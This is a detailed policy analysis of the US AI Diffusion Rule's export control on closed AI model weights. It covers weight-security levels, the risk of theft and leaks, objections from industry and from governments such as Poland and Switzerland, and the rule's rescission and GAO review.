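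| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, restricted interfaces, a program against insider threats |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on output rate, federal standards for highly sensitive cloud data |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for storing weights, eight independent layers of security |

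BIS's conditions fell between RAND's SL3 and SL4. The requirements for dedicated devices, narrow interfaces and an insider-threat program match SL3, while the federal cloud standard appears at SL4. BIS also limited how fast data could leave each interface, but did not require operators to build those limits into hardware, which RAND recommended at SL4. It left out other SL4 measures, such as four independent layers of security.

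Foreign sites that met the conditions would probably have been well defended against the terrorist organization in BIS's example, since RAND puts such groups at SL3. They would have been much less secure against a leading state that made stealing a particular model a top priority. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

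RAND's experts also disagreed about one of BIS's main conditions, a limit on output rates. A weights file is large, so a thief who can only remove it slowly is more likely to be caught. Some experts thought the limit was extremely useful and would hardly interfere with normal work, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate use.

### Whether an export license can stop a thief

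The control could protect weights from hackers only indirectly, because someone who breaks into a developer's servers would ignore the license requirement. It would have to work through the companies that lawfully hold the weights, by limiting the number of places that have a copy and improving security at each one.

The risk of losing the weights depends on both the number of sites that hold them and the security at each site. If each site independently has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of ten sites loses them is about 18 percent. If better security halves the risk at each site, the total falls to just under 10 percent.

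The known leaks also suggest that lawful recipients are a weak point. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted it for anyone to download. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's servers. But the rule would not have covered either model. The largest LLaMA model took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, less than 1 percent of the threshold.

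A more serious problem is that the storage conditions did not apply to copies kept in the United States. A developer that stored all its weights in Virginia had no new security duties under the rule, although weights stolen there would be just as useful to a thief. Most of the important copies are probably in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic typically keep their leading models on American servers and sell access from there. The control was therefore better suited to a future in which developers routinely sent copies abroad than to the way they worked in 2025.

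A rival can also learn from a model without stealing its weights, by training a new model on its answers. RAND's list of attacks includes this method, called distillation. BIS required foreign sites to secure their interfaces against attempts to extract a model, but left ordinary online access unrestricted.

The methods used to build a model may be even harder to protect than its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's earlier framework to these methods. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents and the memories of its staff, and an employee can reveal one in conversation. Better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a competitor that learns them can train a comparable model with fewer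 chips. The weights control would not have stopped this, but weights are easier to secure and, unlike methods, could be used immediately by a group without many chips.

### Whether companies would have protected the weights anyway

The leading developers had commercial reasons to guard models that had cost them tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. BIS observed that the most advanced closed weights were "closely held by their developers". If companies were already careful, a license requirement might have mostly added paperwork.

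RAND argues that a company's own interests may not justify enough security when a theft would also harm other people. Suppose a stolen model would cost its developer $1 billion in lost business and cause $20 billion of damage to others. A security measure that cuts the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer but $210 million to society as a whole. If the measure costs $50 million, the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

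Strong security also slows research. RAND's experts disagreed most about measures at the higher security levels that would make it harder for staff to work together. Some wanted to limit authorized access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. A company that accepts such restrictions on its own may fall behind competitors that do not, so a common requirement can make the restrictions easier to adopt.

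Some evidence suggests that companies had not reached the security level BIS wanted. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This was a personal estimate, since companies do not publish such information. RAND does not expect a system at SL2 to withstand its own insiders. If the estimate is roughly right, BIS's storage conditions would have required many developers to protect their foreign copies better than the originals at home.

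## Industry's case against the rule

Anthropic was unusual among technology companies in supporting the AI Diffusion Rule. Most companies and trade associations that spoke up wanted BIS to withdraw it, or at least drop its limits on chips, because they expected the limits to send foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. They also said that American companies would face compliance costs their rivals avoided, and that BIS had rushed the rule without consulting them. Hardly any objected to the control on model weights.

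### Who objected to what

Industry objections began before BIS published the rule, because a draft leaked in December 2024. On 19 December Ken Glueck, then an executive vice president at Oracle, which sells software and rents out computing power, attacked nearly every part of it in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (2024). The next day five trade associations sent the White House a letter. SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), as the letter is titled, deals only with chips and the computing systems built from them. One of the five was the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. In January ITI also wrote to the Commerce Secretary to object to limits on selling computing systems overseas, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

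When BIS released the rule on 13 January, Nvidia accused the administration of trying to control how American companies design and market chips, computers and "even software" worldwide. "Software" could include AI models, but Nvidia did not mention them. It had a lot at stake in the chip limits because it earned more from sales abroad than at home (Fortune, 2025).

After President Trump took office, several companies asked for the rule to be revised rather than repealed. Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a blog post from February 2025, calls for dropping the numerical limits on foreign data centers and keeping the security standards. In March, OpenAI (2025) advised the White House science office to keep the three groups of countries but move many more countries into the most trusted group and abolish the caps. TechNet (2025), another technology association,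 asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for more targeted controls. In April and May, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) and the European trade body DIGITALEUROPE (2025) responded to BIS's request for comments.

| Speaker | Chips | Cloud services and data centers | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Opposed worldwide controls | Not discussed | Not mentioned |
| Oracle (Glueck) | Opposed country quotas | Opposed the limits and reporting duties for cloud providers | Opposed, in December 2024 only |
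| Microsoft | Opposed caps | Opposed limits on foreign data centers, supported security standards | Not mentioned |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Opposed country groups and caps | Said the rule favored a few large providers | Not mentioned |
| ITI | Opposed limits on selling computing systems | Raised data centers in a joint letter | Not mentioned in its joint letters |
| TechNet | Opposed caps | Wanted clear security standards | One line on open and closed models |
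| OpenAI | Opposed country caps | Supported security requirements | Asked that any control be balanced |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Opposed limits on some EU countries | Concerned about the size of computing clusters | Mentioned only in describing the rule |

The companies most likely to own a covered model did not lead the opposition to the rule. Anthropic wanted some control on weights, and OpenAI wrote only that "Controls on model weights—if any" should balance protecting American technology with getting American models adopted abroad. Google's main concern was the burden on American cloud providers, according to Just Security. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, asked the administration not to restrict exports of open models, which the rule did not cover.

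Supporters of controls had more to say about weights. *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), makes protecting important models stored abroad one of its three main objectives. *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses the growing importance of securing weights and suggests changes to the definition of a controlled model.

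The law firm DLA Piper (2025) had suggested in January that keeping the next generation of models from foreign adversaries might be "a rare area of common ground" between the two administrations. Industry's silence is compatible with that view but is poor evidence of support, since chip companies have no weights to export and trade associations may prefer to focus on the provisions that cost their members most.

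### Oracle's argument against controlling models

Glueck called the control on models "the most absurd idea of all". He argued that hostile countries could do plenty of harm with less advanced models, and could train their own on data from their surveillance systems. Researchers were also learning to build advanced models with less computing power. Finally, the control would no longer apply if the developer published the same model.

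Adversaries would need chips to train their own models, which the claim that they could simply do so does not take into account. Anthropic quoted Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as saying that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power to get the same results as American ones, and perhaps four times once differences in data efficiency were included. Liang named the chip embargo as the main constraint. A copy of a finished American model would have been valuable to developers short of chips.

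Glueck argued that good models would need less computing power, citing BabyLM, a competition for small models trained on roughly as much text as a child hears. BabyLM is weak evidence about the most capable models. DeepSeek's R1, an open model released in January 2025, was much better evidence. Glueck (2025) used R1 to argue against the chip limits in *America Last*, but did not return to the control on weights.

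The exemption for open models was odd, but BIS had explained it, and developers had little incentive to exploit it because publishing a closed model means giving the product away. TechNet seems to have had a similar concern when it asked Lutnick to remove the distinction between open and closed models. But the government could have met the literal request by controlling open models too.

Glueck also doubted that the models were dangerous enough to justify the control. He cited a RAND study which found that the language models of the time gave no meaningful advantage to people planning a large biological attack, who would still have to obtain materials and equipment. He accepted that later models might give them an advantage. BIS was worried about those later models too, so they disagreed about whether to impose a control before there was evidence of danger.

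In January, Oracle's Glueck (2025) conceded in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the United States must control access to chips abroad for developing advanced models that could lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Oracle therefore shared BIS's concern about who trained the most advanced models abroad, but it preferred to address this by controlling large clusters of chips.

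### Whether Chinese chips could replace American ones

When companies warned about losing customers to China, they mostly meant customers for chips and cloud computing. Microsoft compared the situation to 5G telephone networks, where Chinese suppliers had grown rapidly a decade earlier. The think tank ITIF (2025) argued that pressing countries to choose between the United States and China could strengthen China's position. Glueck explained that slower chips could still compete because a customer can do the same work by using more of them, a principle he called "Mario's Law" after the video game.

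A buyer could make up for the lower speed of Huawei's chips by using more of them. According to figures Anthropic gave in April 2025, Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and Nvidia's GB200 performed 2,500 trillion. About 32,000 of the Huawei chips would match 10,000 of Nvidia's, but they would draw 24 megawatts instead of 12. A buyer with cheap electricity might accept the higher power use.

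Finding 32,000 chips would have been harder. Anthropic cited an estimate that only 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were made without defects. It also reported that Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, worth $16 billion, before the Trump administration restricted them in April 2025. They probably would not have ordered so many if Chinese suppliers could meet demand at home, let alone in India and Brazil.

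The Trump administration made a similar assessment after abandoning the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to companies in China. If all were 910Cs, their combined computing power would have equaled that of about 158,000 H100s, roughly three times the allocation BIS had planned for each of more than a hundred countries.

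The limits could have cost American chipmakers sales later, even if a shortage protected them in 2025. Glueck argued that unmet foreign demand would finance Chinese chipmakers, so Beijing would no longer need to subsidize them directly. The Semiconductor Industry Association likewise feared that customers would design American technology out of their systems. Anthropic, which had its own interest as a competitor for the same chips, replied that demand for advanced chips would probably exceed supply for years. If so, Nvidia could sell the chips elsewhere, and limits on foreign sales would cost it little at first. But a foreign customer who had been turned away and built its systems around Huawei's chips might not come back when supplies improved. BIS never enforced the limits, so nobody found out how many customers would have switched.

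Some of the claims were exaggerated. Glueck wrote in January that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent, but showed no calculation. Nvidia recorded nearly half its sales in the United States at the time, so even losing every foreign customer would not have cut its sales by 80 percent.

The rule let a large American cloud company place up to 25 percent of its computing power in middle-tier countries, with no more than 7 percent in any one of them. In February Glueck divided the first limit by the second and concluded that the 143 middle-tier countries had effectively shrunk to three and a half and that most would receive nothing. That follows only if the company fills each country to its limit. A company with a million H100s could instead have put about 1,750 in each of the 143, and other suppliers could have added more.

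### Customers who wanted a copy of the weights

The weights control threatened far fewer sales. The law firm Steptoe put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and wrote that no system had reached that level. The second claim may have been slightly out of date, since outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, above the threshold. The cost estimate also looks low, because training at 40 percent of peak speed would take about 70 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. Steptoe's figure therefore implies a price of $1 an hour, and renting an H100 cost at least twice that. Probably no more than a few companies had a covered model when the rule was due to take effect.

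Those companies could still have served most foreign customers through an API or from their own secure data centers abroad. The AIA exception would also have let them share a model with other American companies such as Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models in its data centers.

A comment on the Cato Institute's website argues that developers need users all over the world because this is the only way to collect data on a global scale for research. This is a reason to avoid losing users, but not a particularly strong objection to this control, because a developer learns more from customers who send requests to its servers than from a customer running a private copy of the model.

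The rule threatened sales of model copies to companies based outside the United States and the 18 partners. OpenAI and Anthropic typically kept their leading models on American servers, so this market was small in 2025, but it could have grown. In his complaints about the cloud rules, Glueck mentioned banks that run cloud systems in their own data centers, national health systems, and "sovereign clouds", which keep a country's data and computing under local control. Such customers might well want a model on their own machines. A Brazilian bank that asked for a closed American model would have faced a presumption of denial, but it could download R1 for free. OpenAI considered R1 at best on par with several American models, which would be good enough for many purposes.

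CSIS thought controlling foreign models trained on American chips would give developers in middle-tier countries a reason to publish their weights, at a time when China was presenting itself as the patron of open-source development. But the incentive applied only to developers able to train models above 10^26 operations, and countries that preferred open models could still choose American ones, such as Meta's Llama.

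In August 2025 the analyst Martin Chorzempa said in WorldECR (2025), an export control journal, that Chinese companies "today dominate open models". Industry had been right that foreign customers would have a credible Chinese alternative, but that alternative emerged while American developers were free to send closed weights to most of the world, since BIS was not enforcing the rule. The leading closed developers mostly chose not to hand over copies, whether or not a license was required. The weights control would have added an obstacle for customers who could persuade a developer to share its weights, and those customers would have found it easier to go elsewhere as the open models improved.

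### Compliance costs

In its three posts, Oracle described the work involved in complying with the rule but didn't give a dollar figure. Microsoft, TechNet and the Semiconductor Industry Association did the same.

In their December letter, the five associations said exporters would have to add up global chip sales, including their competitors', to know whether a country had reached its cap. TechNet repeated this in March. By then BIS had taken on tracking each country's total, as the Semiconductor Industry Association acknowledged in its comment, so the complaint described the reported plan more accurately than the published rule.

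The association's own examples were more convincing. Another BIS regulation, published the same week, treated many unfinished chips as advanced AI chips. Since manufacturers send chips from country to country for processing, packaging and testing, the same chips could count against several countries' caps. In the association's example, chips with 0.9 million TPP would count as 2.7 million. The association also found that an exception meant to help chip manufacturing covered developing, producing and storing chips, but not repairing them.

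The most important cost complaint for weights was about security standards. Glueck objected to FedRAMP High, the federal cloud standard that BIS also used as the baseline for storing weights, because most commercial data centers had no reason to meet it. In February he claimed that no data center abroad could comply, because the standard requires a location under US jurisdiction.

If that were right, developers could not have used the exception to store weights in any foreign country, and it would have been nearly useless. BIS can't have intended this. In January, Glueck himself had described the location requirement as applying to US government data, and a company's model weights are not government data. Still, a company about to pay for a secure site in Ireland would have wanted BIS to confirm this in writing.

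The storage conditions and the license requirement also applied to foreign companies, so the claim that these costs fell on American companies alone was only partly true. But only American companies had to keep at least half their computing power in the United States to qualify as universal validated end users. Chinese cloud companies using Chinese chips avoided all of these requirements, which was Glueck's main point.

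Microsoft's position suggests that large companies could accept the security standards. The company, which planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in a year, could absorb the cost of audits. The Semiconductor Industry Association, however, warned that the approval system would concentrate the market in a few large cloud providers. That concern applies less to storing weights, because a developer able to pay for 10^26 training operations could probably pay for secure storage too, although the companies to which it wanted to send copies might not be able to.

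### Haste and consultation

BIS issued the regulation as an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. The National Foreign Trade Council's *Export Controls Rulemaking* (2025), a letter to President Biden from six trade associations, called this an "unprecedented abandonment" of normal practice. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said BIS had acted "without any meaningful input from industry", Mobile World Live reported. BIS invited comments afterward, but the deadline was 15 May, the day companies had to start complying.

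The five associations also objected that the government had, as they understood it, labeled the draft "not economically significant", although the threshold for economic significance was $200 million. The label was implausible because, by Anthropic's figures, an order of 1,700 H100s, small enough to need no license, was worth about $40 million, so six such orders would have passed the threshold.

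The associations overstated how unusual the procedure was. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and take comments before issuing a rule, and BIS had issued its major chip rules of 2022 and 2023 the same way. Companies had also learned enough about the draft to lobby against it. According to Glueck, the draft in early January gave companies 60 days to comply, and the published rule gave them 120. Not every late change favored industry, since BIS dropped Poland and Switzerland from the list of trusted countries over the same period.

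Supporters had reasons for moving quickly. The House China Select Committee (2025) wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 2 January in favor of worldwide controls, saying that Chinese companies were using foreign subsidiaries and rented computers to get around the existing ones. Anthropic was worried about stockpiling. But Glueck thought any AI crisis could wait 90 days, and wanted BIS to withdraw the rule and start again with a proposal.

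Stockpiling is a good reason not to announce limits on chips in advance, but a much weaker one for weights, because at most a few companies had a model that the control would cover. BIS could have published the weights provisions as a proposal and lost very little. It would probably also have corrected some mistakes, such as the contradictions between the preamble and the amendments. Those contradictions would have supported the charge that the rule was rushed, but the companies and associations making that charge did not mention them.

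Some of the same companies later complained that there was no published rule. In July 2026, after the Trump administration had restricted access to two advanced models, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules".

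## Partner governments' case against the rule

Technology companies warned that they would lose foreign customers under the AI Diffusion Rule. Some of those customers' governments also complained, particularly American allies that BIS had left off its list of 18 partners. Their complaints were mostly about chips, but BIS used the same list to determine which companies could receive covered model weights without a license. A government that got its country onto the list would therefore have solved both problems.

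### The split in the European Union

Ten EU members were among the 18 partners. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, Portugal, Austria and the Baltic states, were in the middle group, which faced limits on chips.

The European Commission objected on 13 January, the day BIS released the rule, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission concerned about restrictions announced by Joe Biden* (2025). In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners for technology and trade argued that selling the EU advanced chips without limits was in America's own economic and security interest. They pointed to close cooperation on security and called the EU an economic opportunity, "not a security risk". Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) also reported concern about EU plans to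 train AI models on European supercomputers.

Three days later, Virkkunen discussed the rule with Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski. According to Standerski's (2025) reply to a member of parliament, Virkkunen told him she had called the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, to express deep concern. She also said that discriminating between member states was incompatible with the single market, and that she expected Washington to put all of them in the top group. The Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* likewise warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market".

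The rule would have interfered directly with the EU's single market, which lets goods and services move freely between member states. A German company could have bought unlimited chips under the AIA exception, but only after promising not to pass them to any company located or based outside the United States and the 18 partners without permission from BIS, according to the copy of the amendments in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws. A distributor in Berlin could therefore have shipped the chips to Madrid but would have needed permission to ship them to Warsaw. A French developer could have sent a covered model to a Spanish bank under the exception, but would have needed a license to send it to a Portuguese one.

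This argument is a stronger case that the split would hurt Europe than that the United States should avoid it, since Washington has no duty to protect the single market. EU members share one regulation on dual-use exports, but each issues its own licenses and handles its own enforcement. BIS could reasonably have trusted some members more than others, but the governments it trusted less wanted to know why.

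### Poland's search for an explanation

Standerski told parliament that his ministry knew of no consultation with Poland before the announcement, and called Poland's place in the middle group incomprehensible and unacceptable. On 14 January, Polish officials asked US embassy staff why Poland was not in the top group, and the staff could not tell them. Two days later, Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, met officials from three Polish ministries. The American side suggested that it might review the decision but gave no details.

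BIS's official criteria included strong export controls, but the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2025) found the classification unclear and questioned why Israel, Switzerland and so many EU countries did not qualify.

BIS's older country lists make the choice look even odder. Countries in its Country Group A:5 can receive many sensitive items under a license exception, and that group already included Poland, Switzerland, the Baltic states and India. Taiwan was in a less favored group, A:6, along with Israel and Singapore. The new rule put Taiwan ahead of all these countries. BIS may have had good reasons, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it can't have considered only Poland's record on export controls.

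One Polish member of parliament suspected that the problem was Poland's failure to exclude "high-risk" technology suppliers, a term that in Europe usually refers to Chinese companies such as Huawei. In a separate reply, Standerski (2025) listed Poland's spending on cybersecurity and its cooperation with American agencies, including the NSA and CIA, but did not address the question about suppliers.

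Poland held the rotating presidency of the EU Council at the time, so it could also make its case through the EU. On 28 January, the Polish committee running the presidency approved talking points that described the rule as a dangerous precedent and objected that it broke up the EU as a single trading bloc. By 6 February, Poland and other member states had sent their positions to the Commission, which promised to raise the matter with the Trump administration.

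### Limits on national computing power

Officials in the middle group also objected to another country deciding how much computing power their countries could have. Standerski said that the limits might not halt Polish AI development in the short term, but that there were concerns about the long term, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025).

Piotr Sankowski, a computer scientist who had led a state-funded Polish AI research center, concluded more bluntly that middle-group countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI* (2025). This was close to what the Biden administration intended. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the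 Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and "closely allied countries", which apparently did not include Poland, even though it is a NATO member.

In Switzerland, Economics Minister Guy Parmelin publicly wondered whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow Switzerland's development. Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance* reports an estimate by the Swiss nonprofit CH++ that the country's allocation for 2025 through 2027 would cover about 16,500 of the latest chips. The commonly cited figure of 50,000 refers to the slower H100. CH++ thought the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use 60 percent of the allocation.

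The rule threatened the national supercomputer, Alps, less than the debate suggested. Alps has 10,752 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, each with about the same TPP as an H100, so a second Alps would have used just over a fifth of the allocation. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it. The supercomputing center had enough chips for the time being and gave 2028 to 2032 as an example of when it might upgrade. But Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the AI center at the Swiss university EPFL, said he could not plan for the next five years without knowing whether his orders would arrive.

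Israel's government was worried about defense. Elad Dvir, who heads AI work at the Defense Ministry, told the Knesset that the ministry was preparing to speed up purchases before the rule required it to explain how it would use the chips. He said Israel was "moving away from defense independence", according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. Most Israeli companies and institutions would probably have stayed under the license-free limit of about 1,700 H100s. Globes expected a bigger effect on American cloud companies, which would have less reason to build large data centers in Israel because they could place no more than 7 percent of their computing power there.

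Needing US permission also gave these countries a reason to look for other suppliers. Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) cites industry experts who thought the limits might push countries toward China. Chinese chips were too scarce in 2025 for countries to switch to them, but good Chinese models were already free to download.

### Which models they could host, and who would control them

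Under the weights control, an American developer could still have run a covered model in its own secure data center in Warsaw, Singapore or Riyadh. But a Polish bank, a Saudi oil company or an Indian ministry that wanted a copy on its own servers would have faced a presumption of denial. This is a serious limitation for a government, because a foreign company would decide who could use the model and when to switch it off, even if the data center was in the government's own capital.

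The rules for large data centers reflected this division. An Emirati company that became a national validated end user could have installed the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in the UAE by 2027. But the security guidelines, as reproduced by AGORA, would have let it store covered weights in a middle-group country only if a company based in the United States or one of the 18 partners owned or operated the data center. The Emirati company could therefore have kept ownership by hiring an American operator, but it could not have both owned and run the data center.

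A country's own models could also have fallen under American control. Suppose a Polish research institute trained a closed model in Poland with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips, at a time when no open model was nearly as good. The institute could have used its own model freely, but because of the chips, it would have needed an American license to give a copy to a Polish hospital, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The institute's only easy way to share the weights with other Polish organizations would have been to publish them.

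On grounds of sovereignty, this objection seems stronger than the one to the chip limits, since it concerns a Polish model passing between two Polish organizations. But it was hypothetical in 2025, and governments had more immediate reasons to complain about chips. The UAE's Falcon 180B, one of the largest models from a middle-group country, took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train, less than 4 percent of the threshold, and its developer had published the weights.

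Companies and ministries in all these countries could still have used American models through an API, including from servers in their own countries. That is usually enough for a bank summarizing documents or a hospital drafting letters. API access is less suitable for a defense ministry that can't send secrets to a foreign company's servers, or for any user that needs guaranteed continued service. Under the rule, a government that wanted its own copy of a model could no longer have got one just by offering a developer enough money.

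### Whether an agreement with Washington would have helped

BIS could reply that a government could double its country's allocation by giving the United States suitable assurances. However, BIS's list of countries that had done so was empty when BIS published it.

Companies hoping to become national validated end users might also have needed such an agreement. One passage in the amendments said only that the United States "may" seek government assurances first, but the security guidelines made an arrangement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. Either government could later cancel the arrangement, and the company could then lose its status. A company spending billions of dollars on a data center would have had to consider that risk.

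None of this would have made model weights easier to get. BIS applied the presumption of denial to countries outside its list of 18 partners, and giving assurances put a country on a different list. Even if Poland had doubled its chip allocation, Polish companies would have been no closer to getting a covered model. Poland would have had to join the 18, and the amendments gave no procedure for that.

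These governments also wanted to join the top group. When a member of parliament asked what the Polish digital ministry had done to raise the limit from 50,000 chips to 100,000, Standerski listed its meetings about Poland's ranking and did not mention asking for an increase. The member also asked whether the ministry had prepared any controls to offer to Washington as a guarantee. Standerski named none and said the ministry was analyzing the rule to submit comments by 15 May.

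On 5 March, Switzerland's economics ministry signed a contract with the law firm Akin Gump, which would be paid $30,000 a month to try to persuade the US government to make Switzerland a "Tier 1" country. The firm would meet officials, prepare talking points and draft comments on the rule. Kevin Wolf, the former BIS official, signed for the firm, which filed the contract with the FARA Registration Unit (2025), the Justice Department office that registers agents of foreign governments. Tariffs soon became a more pressing problem for Switzerland. In April, the United States announced a rate of 31 percent on Swiss goods, and the head of the Swiss trade office was in Washington for talks that week, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*.

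Israel came closest to having a concession to offer. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the restrictions with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in February and said afterward that the Americans planned to remove them. Globes was doubtful and expected Washington to demand laws against technology leaking to China, which the US had been requesting since 2021. Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?* reports that the economy ministry said it was working on legislation to meet US standards. After four years without such a law, Israel was unlikely to pass one by May.

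The change of administration made an agreement harder to reach. The officials who had written the rule left office a week after releasing it, and their successors had not decided whether to keep it. A Polish deputy minister met a Commerce Department official on 22 January, and Poland's deputy prime minister raised the issue with Vice President JD Vance in Paris. In March, the Polish embassy was still trying to arrange a meeting with the new administration. Standerski called the dialogue "very constructive" and saw a "big chance" of joining the top group, according to a news report on Froggyweb, but no agreement followed before the administration abandoned the rule.

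Governments did not need to act immediately on chips. Each country's allocation was meant to last three years, with use counted from zero in 2025, so few countries would have used it up soon after the May deadline. Companies in the middle group would have faced the presumption of denial for weights from the first day, but so few covered models existed that hardly any of these companies would have been in a position to apply.

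## The Trump administration's case, and how the rule was withdrawn

The Trump administration gave its reasons for dropping the AI Diffusion Rule in a short press release on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The administration repeated the main complaints of industry and partner governments and, like them, said little about model weights. The press release stopped enforcement but could not change the regulations, so the weights control stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months.

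### The administration's reasons

In its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. It also said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule".

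Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the administration would instead pursue a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries.

The Biden administration had also wanted to share AI with trusted countries and deny it to adversaries. The two administrations disagreed mostly about the countries in between, such as Poland, India and Brazil. Kessler's statement did not appear to include a middle group, but he didn't name the trusted countries or explain how the government would choose them.

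Good evidence supported the diplomatic objection, since the European Commission, Poland, Switzerland and others had already protested. The claim about innovation was harder to judge because neither BIS nor the companies gave an estimate of the costs. Both objections applied much more to chips than to weights.

The press release does not mention model weights. The administration may have thought the same objections applied to them, or it may simply have dropped the weights control along with the rest of the rule. Either way, it could end the control without arguing that closed weights were safe to export.

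The Trump administration accepted that advanced models could be dangerous. In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the regulation that repealed the rule, officials warned that foreign companies could use large amounts of computing power to train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The Biden administration had given much the same warning. The Trump administration had also briefly restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, so it was willing to control particular models.

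The November regulation is meant to keep adversaries away from the computers. The Biden administration had also controlled weights, because an adversary with a copy of a finished model can skip the training. Neither the May 2025 press release nor the summary of the November regulation answers that argument.

### A press release against a regulation

Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. But the rule had been in effect since 13 January 2025, and BIS could remove its text from the regulations only by publishing another rule. The press release promised "a regulation formalizing the rescission" and a later replacement rule.

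BIS published two versions of the press release. In the web version, dated 13 May, the Commerce Department "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF, dated 12 May, it "initiated" one. A reader of the web version could easily think the rule was already gone. Commerce later told GAO, Congress's audit office, that it had begun a rulemaking process but had not yet taken final action.

The wording of BIS's press release may have changed in the first few days. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted on 16 May that BIS had published an updated press release. Switzerland had hired Akin, a law firm, to lobby on the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework*, another law firm's alert, described a plan to publish a "Federal Register notice", whereas BIS promised a regulation in the web version of the press release.

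In either version, ECCN 4E091 remained on the Control List. In April 2026, GAO found that the online Code of Federal Regulations still contained the license requirement for weights and red flag 28, the warning to cloud providers that help foreign companies train covered models.

### Senator Warren's request

On 19 November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked GAO whether Commerce should have sent the press release to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to submit each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove the rule.

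GAO asked Commerce for its views in December, received them on 30 January 2026 and issued its decision on 12 May, a year after the press release.

Under the Congressional Review Act, a "rule" includes an agency statement that applies generally, affects future conduct and carries out or interprets law or policy, whatever the agency calls it. The act exempts rules that apply only to particular parties, rules about an agency's own management or staff, and rules of agency procedure that do not substantially affect the rights or obligations of outsiders.

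GAO agreed with Commerce that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to remove the rule. The two agencies disagreed about the instruction not to enforce the rule, which GAO considered separately.

### Commerce's defense and GAO's answer

Commerce argued that the instruction was not a final action either. It relied on a test that a federal appeals court applied in *Soundboard Association v. FTC* in 2018. Under this test, an action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences.

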